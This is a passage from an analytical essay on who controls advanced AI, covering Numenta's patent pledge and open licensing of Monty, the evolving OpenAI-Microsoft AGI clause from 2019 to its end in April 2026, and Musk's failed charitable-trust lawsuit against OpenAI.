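In the pledge, only "Numenta, Inc." promises not to enforce the patents. The text does not mention later owners of the patents, although a small company could easily sell them or fail.

Contreras describes two cases in which the transfer of patents threatened earlier promises. N-Data acquired a patent essential to fast Ethernet, a standard for connecting computers. An earlier owner had promised to license it to anyone for a flat fee of $1,000, but N-Data announced it would not honour the promise. The Federal Trade Commission accused N-Data of unfair competition, and in 2008 the company settled and agreed to keep the promise. In 2011 the bankrupt telecommunications company Nortel proposed to sell about 4,000 patents "free and clear" of other people's claims. Manufacturers and a standards body objected, and the buyers eventually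 agreed to respect Nortel's earlier commitments.

The users got what they wanted both times, but through settlement and negotiation. Contreras concludes that it is still unclear whether the law binds a buyer to a previous owner's pledge. Numenta's users would also be in a weaker position than Nortel's. Large manufacturers depended on Nortel's patents and could afford to object in court, while Monty is an early research system that no comparable industry depends on.

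Their best argument may be that the pledge is a licence, because a licence can survive a sale or a bankruptcy. In 1927 the US Supreme Court described a patent licence as "a mere waiver of the right to sue". Crouch (2013), in *3rd Circuit*, explains how a federal appeals court applied this idea in 2012. The chipmaker Spansion had promised not to sue Apple over certain patents and then went bankrupt. Bankrupt companies can usually abandon contracts that neither side has finished performing, but section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code lets licensees of intellectual property keep their rights. The court held that Spansion's promise was a licence, so Apple kept its rights and would keep them whoever bought the patents.

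But Spansion made its promise to one company in a settlement, while Numenta made its promise to the public. A user who never made an agreement with Numenta might not be able to show a contract for section 365(n) to preserve. Gibbons Law Alert's *Covenants Not to Sue Are Licenses in Bankruptcy* adds that the Spansion decision is non-precedential, so later courts don't have to follow it.

Numenta could easily remove much of this doubt by declaring the pledge irrevocable and selling the patents only to buyers who accept it, or by transferring the patents to the nonprofit. Monty's code is safer in the meantime, because if the project published later versions on stricter terms, other people could keep developing the last free version.

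### Whether a free design prevents a monopoly

Clay argues for openness in *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, a discussion on the Thousand Brains Project's forum. She thinks it unrealistic to expect a powerful technology to stay under the control of one well-meaning organisation, since people who want to do harm will find a way to get it. If everyone can study the technology, more people can find its faults and develop defences. She considers the patents and the pledge essential to "stop centralized control", because they help protect the project from legal attack.

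She adds that Monty, unlike open language models, does not need prohibitive amounts of money or computing power. This matters to her argument because giving away a design does most to prevent a monopoly when people need little else to build AGI.

A forum member called "ash" replied that they had heard the same reasoning for ten years. Ash wrote that earlier open technologies such as face recognition had mostly helped the organisations with the most resources, while others had made new kinds of fraud possible. Monty could be worse, ash argued, because anyone can rent even the most expensive server for a couple of hundred dollars an hour, but production lines and supply chains are "completely off limits" to the public.

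The objection is a good one, because the Thousand Brains Project's *FAQ* calls robotics the system's most natural application. If a car manufacturer and a village repair shop both download Monty, the manufacturer might put it into 100,000 robots and the shop into one. Clay conceded that many future applications would need robots that not everyone can get, and that open-sourcing does not solve every problem. Another member suggested that a system might need a body only while it was learning, and that people could then copy what it had learned onto a cheap device. That would spread its knowledge widely, but the manufacturer would still own far more robots than the shop.

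The same member hoped that Monty would become the Linux of AI. The comparison is useful because large companies made a great deal of money from Linux, a free operating system. Contreras cites research showing that IBM's revenue from Linux services grew from almost nothing to twice its patent revenue within four years. Yet IBM could not stop its competitors from using Linux too. Making a design free can therefore prevent one company from monopolising it, even if big companies gain the most. Five manufacturers with armies of similar robots would be a worrying concentration of wealth, but they could still compete with and check each other, which a single patent owner's customers could not do.

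This protection is weaker than it could be because the MIT licence lets a manufacturer improve Monty, keep the new code secret and patent its own inventions. Numenta used to publish its code under stricter licences. Dubinsky, then its chief executive, told users that the company chose one of these, the GPL, to promote a community that shares its work, whereas a permissive licence lets people keep their changes private. Numenta later used the AGPL, which extends the duty to share to companies that run modified code as an online service. It said at the time that the AGPL was the only way to open the code while protecting its patents and "retaining the value of all this work".

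Numenta gave up some of that value when it moved to the MIT licence and made the pledge, which suggests that the promise was more than a gesture. It also gave up the ability to make other companies share their changes to the code. The AGPL might do more to stop a rich company from privately building the best version of Monty, but it would probably put off many of the businesses that Numenta wants to attract.

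### Why a licence for everyone includes armies

When Numenta released Monty's code, it said it wanted others to use the approach "in any way people like". A missile manufacturer therefore has the same permission as a hospital. Neither the MIT licence nor the pledge mentions military use or funding.

Subutai Ahmad, Numenta's chief executive, told Reuters that the company would closely monitor how people used the technology, and that its response would depend on how the technology matured. This seems unlikely to restrain an army, because anyone can copy the code without telling Numenta how they will use it, and the licence gives the company no grounds to object if it finds out.

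Meta has already faced this problem with a much more capable technology. Nellis reports that making its AI freely available helped Meta catch up with rivals such as OpenAI, but also led to the Chinese military using it. Meta could not take back models that others had already copied, and it had little prospect of enforcing its licence, whatever the terms, against China's armed forces. Freely available models may not increase the concentration of power between countries, since an army is less likely to gain a decisive lead from a model that its rivals can also use. But they could still help each government control its own citizens.

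Some developers use Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) to keep their work open while forbidding harmful uses. These licences let people use and share a system as long as they avoid a list of prohibited purposes, and usually require them to pass on the same restrictions. But a developer can forbid a use only by keeping the right to sue over it, so a developer that uses these licences cannot give up its exclusive rights completely.

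It could give up most of them, though. Numenta already keeps its patents for use against companies that sue first, and could add a condition that users must not build weapons. Commercial companies would often obey, because their lawyers read licences and their customers ask about them. An army would be much harder to stop. The developer would have to discover a use that might be secret and then find a court willing to act. In the United States, section 1498 of Title 28 lets the federal government use a patented invention without permission, and the owner can claim compensation but cannot get an order to stop the use. Copyright would be no more effective, because it protects code but not the ideas behind it, so military programmers could read the Thousand Brains Project's published research and write their own version.

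A ban on all military use would also rule out harmless work, as OpenAI's did, while a ban on weapons alone would still allow surveillance. With either ban, the code would no longer meet the usual definition of open source, which does not allow a licence to exclude particular fields of work. Some contributors and companies would stay away for that reason.

A restriction is weaker still if its author has few rights to enforce. *Responsible Disclosure, Ethical Oversight, and Research Documentation* (Van Derven, 2025), a statement attached to an independent designer's "Visual Thought AGI Blueprint", forbids the blueprint's use in weapons, in oppressive surveillance, and by armed forces "without civilian oversight". Armed forces with civilian oversight could apparently use it for anything except weapons and oppressive surveillance. Van Derven calls his terms a "RAIL-style" licence, but describes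 a violation as a breach of an "ethical contract". He does not give up commercial rights or refuse military money. His timeline includes a draft patent, and he emailed the blueprint to DARPA before publishing it. He says he has built no code or working model, so there is no evidence that the design would work. In another version of the statement, *Responsible Disclosure, Intent, and Ethical Positioning Statement* (2025), he adds that he generated the blueprint almost entirely with ChatGPT. American copyright protects only what humans have written, so he may own very little to license.

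## OpenAI and Microsoft: commercial rights that were to end at AGI

Unlike Numenta, which gave everyone the same rights to its design, OpenAI sold commercial rights to one company, Microsoft, on terms that excluded AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote these terms several times, and the terms they announced in April 2026 do not depend on AGI.

### What OpenAI sold in 2019

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and become its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed a lot of capital for computing power and would raise it by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", because building a product, the obvious way to earn the money, would have changed its focus. Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling these technologies. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had no obligation to license any particular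 technology and would not do so if this went against its mission.

OpenAI later explained "pre-AGI" on a web page that VentureBeat quoted, writing that AGI would be "excluded from IP [intellectual property] licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". The six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent were to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in a lawsuit that another founder, Elon Musk, had brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defines AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's Charter does.

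According to the AI news site The Decoder, the clause was meant to keep a technology that might change the world from ending up solely with one profit-driven company. OpenAI's founders had already argued about a similar danger. In 2017 Musk wanted initial control of a planned for-profit version of OpenAI. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the organisation existed to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They feared that Musk would keep absolute control as AGI came closer, even if he did not intend to at the time. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) includes their email. If intentions can change as AGI approaches, it makes sense to agree on limits while AGI is still remote.

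Microsoft also conceded little by agreeing so early to give up rights to AGI, because its own experts did not expect AGI soon. In January 2018 the head of its AI research, Harry Shum, told colleagues that he had seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI on a visit to OpenAI a year earlier, according to court records that the technology news site GeekWire examined.

Microsoft's rights left OpenAI free to sell its own models. In 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful language model, and Musk complained that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied by text that Microsoft had received a copy for its own products and that OpenAI could still sell access to the model to everyone. The licence was exclusive in that no third company could have the same rights.

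### A test measured in profits

In January 2023 Microsoft invested another $10 billion. The agreement from that year reportedly contained a more concrete test for AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a press account of documents OpenAI gave its investors. Under this test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion in total. Neither company has published this wording.

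The profit test still relies on a forecast, because it concerns a system's "ability to generate" profits, although a sum of money looks easier to check than a comparison with human workers. The test also changed whom the clause protected. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit condition as an addition to the older definition, so a system that outperformed people at most work would not count as AGI until it could also generate the required profits for investors. If OpenAI sold such a system cheaply to spread its benefits, or competitors forced its prices down, Microsoft might keep its rights longer. At the time of the report, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

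OpenAI still had the power to declare AGI, but events in November 2023 cast doubt on how freely its directors could use it. The directors dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft. Within days, Microsoft had prepared a subsidiary to employ him and his colleagues, at an estimated cost of $25 billion, and many of OpenAI's staff were threatening to leave. Altman returned, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board.

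Microsoft had no seat on the board, yet its executives commented on possible new directors as Altman proposed them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later testified that OpenAI's leaders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. GeekWire reported from the trial that he had objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. The board still had the legal right to cut Microsoft off from AGI, but any director considering this now knew that Microsoft could offer jobs to OpenAI's entire staff and that OpenAI's models ran in Microsoft's datacentres.

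### How Microsoft gained rights to AGI in October 2025

By 2025 the two companies were in a serious commercial dispute over the clause. According to a press report summarised by OODA Loop, OpenAI's executives thought they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Microsoft wanted to remove the clause and OpenAI refused. Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder quoted Nadella, who had called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to claim that it had reached an AGI milestone.

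OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent to turn its for-profit arm, which capped investors' returns, into a more conventional company. A funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of the year. Under the 2019 partnership agreement, major decisions needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it. A Microsoft executive testified that the conversion was one of these decisions. Microsoft could therefore block both the conversion and the SoftBank funding, although it had no seat on OpenAI's board.

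Microsoft (2025) announced the resulting agreement on 28 October. It would now take an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and different rights would end at different times:

| Microsoft's right | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Using OpenAI's models and products, including any that reach AGI | 2032 |
| Using OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verifies AGI, or 2030 if that comes first |
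| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property | AGI |
| A share of OpenAI's revenue | When the panel verifies AGI |

The change in the first row reversed the promise of 2019. Microsoft would now have rights to AGI, subject to unspecified "safety guardrails", and could sell products based on it for up to seven years. Microsoft gave up less under the research row than it seems, because the agreement did not count model weights, model architecture or the code for running and fine-tuning models as research. It did count models that OpenAI intended only for internal use, so after AGI OpenAI could apparently have kept its most advanced systems from Microsoft by not releasing them to anyone.

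OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was a little over $20 billion, so the payments came to about $4 billion a year if the percentage applied to all of it. A declaration of AGI would have ended the payments, so OpenAI still had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to deny that it had been reached.

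An independent panel was a sensible answer to this conflict of interest, but the announcement did not name its members or explain who would choose them or what evidence they would use. The panel also had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, so OpenAI could delay AGI, in the legal sense, indefinitely.

The new terms also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which implies that earlier terms had restricted this. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to pursue AGI before anyone declared that it had been achieved, its models would have to stay within limits on computing power. But these limits were significantly higher than the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

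### The end of the clause in April 2026

In February 2026, Amazon, Microsoft's main competitor in cloud computing, planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI and Microsoft responded on 27 February with a joint statement saying that Microsoft kept its exclusive licence and that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for recognising it had not changed. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers.

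Two months later, the companies changed the contract. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI could now offer all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress".

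Willison takes that last phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and Directions on Microsoft agrees. They are probably right, because the licence now ends on a date, the payments end on a date or at the cap, and the announcement does not mention AGI. Nor does it mention the expert panel or Microsoft's rights to research methods, which were to end at AGI under the October terms. Those rights could still end at AGI, but none of the published 2026 terms depends on it.

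The cap on the payments is reportedly $38 billion. At 20% of revenue, OpenAI would reach it after taking in $190 billion, more than nine times its 2025 revenue. OpenAI could no longer end the payments early by declaring AGI, but the total it could owe was now limited. Microsoft lost its exclusivity and no longer had to worry about an AGI declaration.

### Why the clause gave way

Nobody found a definition of AGI that was both clear and faithful to the purpose of the clause. The Charter's wording left room for years of argument over what counts as most economically valuable work. Profits are easier to measure, but a profit test mostly protects investors. A panel can settle a dispute, but only by using its own judgement where the definition is unclear. The companies finally chose dates, which are clear but don't depend on whether AGI has been achieved.

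In March 2025, OpenAI wrote that it no longer expected AGI to arrive as a sudden break, and that the first AGI would be one stage in a steady improvement, The Decoder reported. Gradual progress does not suit a clause that takes away valuable rights at a single moment. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* argued that a secret agreement over such large sums made a contractual dispute almost inevitable. OpenAI could use its right only by winning that dispute, so the right was worth less to it than one with a clear trigger and was easier to trade away.

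Microsoft also had far more to lose than in 2019. In January 2023 its president, Brad Smith, told its board that the $13 billion it was putting into OpenAI could return $92 billion. The contract that denied Microsoft rights to AGI also let it approve or reject changes to OpenAI's structure. In 2025 that power helped Microsoft more than the AGI clause helped OpenAI. The published records don't show OpenAI explicitly trading AGI rights for Microsoft's approval of its conversion, but Microsoft gave the approval and gained the rights in the same agreement, when OpenAI needed a quick decision.

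The clause was meant to benefit humanity, but only OpenAI and Microsoft were parties to the contract. OpenAI did not breach the clause by changing it, since two companies can generally change their contract whenever both agree. American courts let outsiders enforce a contract only if the parties intended to give them that right, and a general hope of benefiting the world would hardly show that intent. Musk's lawsuit was mainly about OpenAI's duties as a charity, and he lost because he sued too late, as The American Lawyer (2026) notes. OpenAI writes that it discussed its restructuring with the attorneys general of California and Delaware for nearly a year, but their authority came from supervising charities, not from the contract with Microsoft.

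The clause served OpenAI mainly as a source of bargaining power over Microsoft, because OpenAI could threaten to declare AGI. OpenAI had a strong interest in defending the clause until it could get more by trading it away. After that, nobody else could defend it in OpenAI's place.

There are respectable reasons for giving up the old clause. OpenAI could argue that without the SoftBank money it might have fallen behind developers with no charitable parent. The April terms also removed the financial motive for either company to misjudge whether a system was AGI. If billions of dollars a year depend on that judgment, outsiders have little reason to trust the developer or its main investor to make it. Under the old clause, even an honest public warning that AGI had arrived could have looked like a negotiating tactic.

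### Ending a partner's rights does not open the technology

If OpenAI had built AGI in 2024, its board had declared it, and Microsoft had accepted the decision, Microsoft would have had no right to use or sell the new system. OpenAI alone would have held the weights, the research and every commercial right, so the clause would have concentrated control of AGI further.

OpenAI's founders planned to put AGI under a trustworthy owner, not to give it to everyone or to prevent anyone from owning it. In June 2015, Altman proposed the laboratory to Musk and suggested that a foundation own the technology and that five people decide how to use it for the good of the world whenever this was not obvious. Six months later, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk agreed.

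This may still be better than leaving AGI with Microsoft, whose directors answer to shareholders. A nonprofit board with a duty to the public might restrict dangerous uses, share the income or refuse to use AGI to dominate others. But this depends entirely on the board. The fear that Brockman and Sutskever expressed about Musk in 2017 applies equally to anyone else who controls OpenAI when it reaches AGI, and the clause did nothing to restrain that person.

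Under the non-exclusive licence of 2026, a business can now buy access to the same OpenAI model from Amazon as well as Microsoft, which may lower its costs and makes it less dependent on one cloud company. The business does not receive the weights or any right to study, copy or modify the model. Amazon also has weaker rights than Microsoft, because it has permission to sell a service but no licence to the underlying technology. OpenAI may grant others a licence like Microsoft's but doesn't have to, whereas Numenta's terms already let anyone copy its code without asking.

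The October 2025 agreement allowed OpenAI to release models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, if they met "requisite capability criteria". This suggests that Microsoft's rights had previously limited what OpenAI could publish, and that removing a partner's exclusive rights can make openness possible. But OpenAI still decides whether to release a model, and the companies did not explain whether the criteria would allow the release of one powerful enough to affect the concentration of power.

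The same agreement let OpenAI supply its models to American national security agencies through any cloud provider. Exclusivity had also restricted these sales, so relaxing it made OpenAI's technology easier for the armed forces to buy.

### Who gained power under each version

| Version | Who was to recognise AGI | What Microsoft would then lose | Who gained most from the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
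| 2019 | OpenAI's nonprofit board | All rights to AGI | OpenAI's board, on paper |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI, under a profit test | All rights to AGI, but perhaps much later | Microsoft and other early investors |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Exclusivity, research rights and its revenue share | Microsoft |
| April 2026 | Nobody, under the published terms | Nothing, under the published terms | OpenAI and competing cloud companies |

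The board's power in 2019 was mostly formal because OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power. After declaring AGI, OpenAI would have had to run it in Microsoft's datacentres, despite having just ended Microsoft's rights, or find other datacentres. OpenAI has since reduced this dependence. Six days after the October agreement, it signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business, although it had also promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft.

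The effect of the October 2025 agreement on concentration of power is harder to judge. Microsoft gained rights that the original clause was meant to deny it, and became freer to build AGI itself. Yet two companies with access to the same AGI could check each other, though Microsoft would be a weak check on OpenAI because it owned about 27% of the company and would lose money if OpenAI did badly. The two might also cooperate against everyone else, since they profit from each other's success.

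In April 2026 OpenAI became free to choose which companies sell its models, which makes it harder for any one of them to dictate terms. Amazon and other cloud companies gained a product to sell, and they can compete on price and service. But they all depend on OpenAI, which still decides what to build, what to release and what to keep for its own use.

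## OpenAI's charitable mission and the attempt to enforce it in court

The AGI clause was a bargain between two companies, which could rewrite it whenever both agreed. OpenAI also made promises as a charity. It can't drop those just by agreeing with a business partner, because state officials supervise charities and donors can sometimes sue them. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders and largest early donors, sued. He lost in May 2026 because he had waited too long, and the court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

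### What OpenAI promised between 2015 and 2018

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers described OpenAI's founding in a January 2026 ruling, available on FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The founders agreed that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI, and in December 2015 they created a nonprofit to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. They stated that OpenAI would not exist for anyone's private gain, and that its technology would benefit the public and OpenAI would "seek to open source" it.

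The words "seek to" made the promise of openness weaker than the promise about private gain. Musk later complained that OpenAI had become closed, even though he had agreed with Sutskever early on that it could share less over time.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI accepted a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, alongside its promise about concentrated power. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put someone else's interests before their own. OpenAI was more guarded about openness, saying that it published most of its research at the time but expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns.

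The Charter's most unusual promise is to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case, but gave a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years as a typical trigger.

If a competitor announced that it had reached this point, OpenAI would decide whether to believe the forecast, whether the competitor's values were acceptable and whether it took safety seriously. A company about to lose the race has a strong incentive to answer no to at least one of these questions. The offer could also work against the Charter's aim of avoiding concentrated power. If OpenAI put its staff and computers behind the leading project, the race might slow down, but that project would have one fewer competitor able to check it.

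### The principles of April 2026

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It appeared on 26 April, the day before the trial of Musk's suit began. In June, OpenAI (2026) said these principles shape how it builds AI and takes part in public policy.

| Subject | Charter (2018) | Principles (2026) |
|---|---|---|
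| Mission | AGI should benefit all of humanity | The same |
| Concentrated power | Avoid enabling uses that "unduly concentrate power" | Resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few" |
| A competitor close to AGI | Stop competing and start assisting, on conditions | Expect periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" |
| Duty to humanity | Comes first; OpenAI will minimise conflicts of interest | No equivalent |
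| Publishing research | Most of it in 2018, less in future | No equivalent |
| Who decides about AI | No equivalent | Democratic processes, not AI labs alone |
| Changing the rules | No equivalent | OpenAI may update its positions and will explain when, how and why |

The new text is more direct about power in one respect, because Altman names "a small handful of companies" controlling superintelligence as the danger. He proposes putting general AI in the hands of as many people as possible. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that he doesn't mention the alternative of a market with many competing providers, so OpenAI could remain a central provider and still call the result decentralised. Someone who uses AGI through an OpenAI account has access to it but no control over it, since OpenAI can change the model, raise the price or close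 the account.

Altman's call for democratic decisions goes beyond anything in the Charter, but he doesn't name a vote or an institution that could overrule OpenAI. The Decoder questions how the idea would work while AI companies spend millions on lobbying.

The new principles don't include the Charter's 2018 offer to stop competing. Altman expects OpenAI to need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That could mean a joint pause, but OpenAI would remain a competitor. There is a reasonable case for the change, because the offer assumed that one project would pull ahead as it neared AGI. If several companies are close together, an agreement among all of them might be more useful than one company joining another. However, the new principles include no condition that would require OpenAI to act, whereas the Charter at least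 gave an example of one.

### When a gift binds a charity

If someone gives a hospital $1 million for its general purposes, the hospital can spend it on anything within its charitable work. If the donor gives the money to support medical research, the gift can create a charitable trust. The hospital then holds the money for that purpose and breaches the trust if it spends it on a car park instead. To find a charitable trust, California courts look for a sign that the donor intended to create one, some property to put in it, and a charitable purpose.

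A charitable trust benefits the public, or some large part of it, so no individual is the obvious plaintiff. If everyone could sue, charities might spend their donations on lawyers. American states therefore leave enforcement mainly to their attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

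Since 1964, California has also let trustees and others with a "special interest" in a charitable trust sue to enforce it, because its Supreme Court thought leaving all enforcement to the attorney general was impractical. In 2005, an appeals court let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) over a professorship the donor had paid for. The *Restatement of Trusts*, a summary of the law that American courts often follow, used to exclude donors but has included them since 2012. In her January ruling, Gonzalez Rogers relied on these authorities to let Musk sue, even though he had given his money through intermediaries.

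### What the attorneys general obtained in 2025

In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit moved "substantially all" of its intellectual property, and all its employees, to a for-profit subsidiary, so by 2025 it owned little of the technology directly. OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of this business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review in October 2024 and hired her own financial adviser. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. On 28 October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a company that can earn money for shareholders but also has a stated public purpose.

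The conditions appear in Jennings's announcement and in California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement of 28 clauses.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Only the nonprofit's board appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | This lasts while the nonprofit holds a special class of shares, which its board may give up |
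| Safety and security | The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' income | Other decisions do not have this rule |
| Releases | The nonprofit's safety committee keeps its power to halt a release, even one that OpenAI's risk thresholds allow | No outsider can make the committee act |
| Separate directors | Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must not sit on the company's board | All the others may sit on both |
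| Warning | California gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's control or mission | Notice is not a veto |

None of the 28 clauses requires OpenAI to publish its research or code. The nonprofit gets free access to the company's research and models, but the terms must "preserve the value of the intellectual property". California therefore accepted OpenAI's exclusive rights and made sure the nonprofit shared in them. The agreement does not mention military work.

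OpenAI must also keep publishing the Charter, and the Delaware Department of Justice adds that the company must use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. The offer to assist a competitor therefore formally remains, although Altman's principles omit it. But the 21-day notice applies to the company's formal mission, not to the Charter, so OpenAI could probably rewrite the offer without notifying California first.

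Bonta can take a dispute over the agreement to the San Francisco Superior Court, which makes its terms much firmer than an ordinary company policy. But he and OpenAI are the only parties, and they can agree to end it. His office also has interests besides the mission. The agreement begins with praise for the thousands of jobs OpenAI has created, and its first clause keeps the company's headquarters in California. A state that values OpenAI as an employer might hesitate to block its most profitable product.

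Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's directors did dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of them left, so the episode is weak evidence that the control is real. It would be stronger evidence if the safety committee stopped a release that the company badly wanted.

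### Musk's claims and his evidence

Musk sued in federal court in August 2024, arguing that his donations had created a charitable trust on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. He alleged that Altman and Greg Brockman breached this trust and enriched themselves, and that Microsoft helped them.

Gonzalez Rogers put Musk's donations at about $38 million. Musk gave $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and paid $12.7 million for OpenAI's offices until September 2020. The Republic reported $40 million plus four Tesla cars, and Fortune (2025) reported that Musk's lawyer had put the figure at about $45 million.

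Musk's strongest evidence dates from 2017, when the founders were arguing about how to raise more money. He told the others to leave or to "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent a similar assurance. But in November Brockman wrote in his private notes that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they switched to a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". He added that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

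Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, understood OpenAI's original purpose much as Musk did. When he read about OpenAI's commercial plans in 2018, he wondered whether its big donors knew about them. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

But Musk had no written contract. When Gonzalez Rogers asked why, his lawyer answered that Musk's relationship with Altman had been "built on trust". Musk had also suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow", so he did not object in principle to tying it to a business. Altman and Brockman testified that he had demanded control of OpenAI and stopped funding it when they refused.

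In March 2025 the judge refused to block the restructuring because she thought it was a toss-up whether a trust existed. If one did, she wrote, the balance "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs", as Fortune reported. In January 2026 she left a jury to decide whether Musk had attached his two conditions.

### What Musk asked for

Musk's demands changed shortly before the trial. In a court filing of 10 April, OpenAI (2026) said that in January he had asked only for a payment to himself of more than $100 billion from the nonprofit, the charity he said he was protecting. His expert, Paul Wazzan, had calculated the sum by multiplying the value of the for-profit business by the nonprofit's share of it, then by the portion of that share Wazzan attributed to Musk's contributions.

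On 7 April Musk asked instead for all the money to go to the nonprofit. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the October 2025 restructuring, and hold OpenAI to its original commitments under permanent supervision. That supervision would have covered every future product release and fundraising round. OpenAI called this an ambush and objected that a court could not manage a company's business decisions indefinitely. OpenAI had a stake in the outcome, but its practical objection was sound, because a judge has no special ability to decide whether each new model serves humanity.

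Musk's new demands suited a case about a charity much better than his earlier demand, although he made them only three weeks before the trial. By the verdict, Wazzan's estimate was $134 billion.

### A verdict about dates

The trial began on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had brought his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

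Musk had three years to sue over the trust from when he discovered the breach or had reason to. He sued in August 2024, so he had to show that he neither knew of the breach nor had reason to know of it before August 2021. He said he had not understood what was happening until 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI, by his account, removed its limits on profit. OpenAI answered that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit subsidiary in 2019.

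Much of the record supported OpenAI on this point. Altman had sent Musk draft terms for the subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. Musk testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled", and in 2020 he complained publicly that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. In Musk's favour, the January ruling had found no evidence that Altman told him OpenAI had moved nearly all its assets out of the nonprofit, but the jurors evidently thought he knew enough anyway.

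The verdict did not settle whether Musk's donations created a trust or whether OpenAI breached it. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, nevertheless called the decision "substantive", arguing that Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. Musk called it a "calendar technicality", according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026). Both men exaggerated, since delay is a real legal reason to reject a claim but does not show that the claim is false.

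Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder, 2026). The judge hinted that Musk would find this difficult, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). The timing was a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn factual findings supported by substantial evidence. No written final judgment or appeal ruling is publicly known. The court had set aside other claims for a second phase, including antitrust claims against OpenAI and OpenAI's own claims against Musk. Federal courts usually enter final judgment only after resolving every claim, which may delay an appeal.

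### OpenAI's case for what it did

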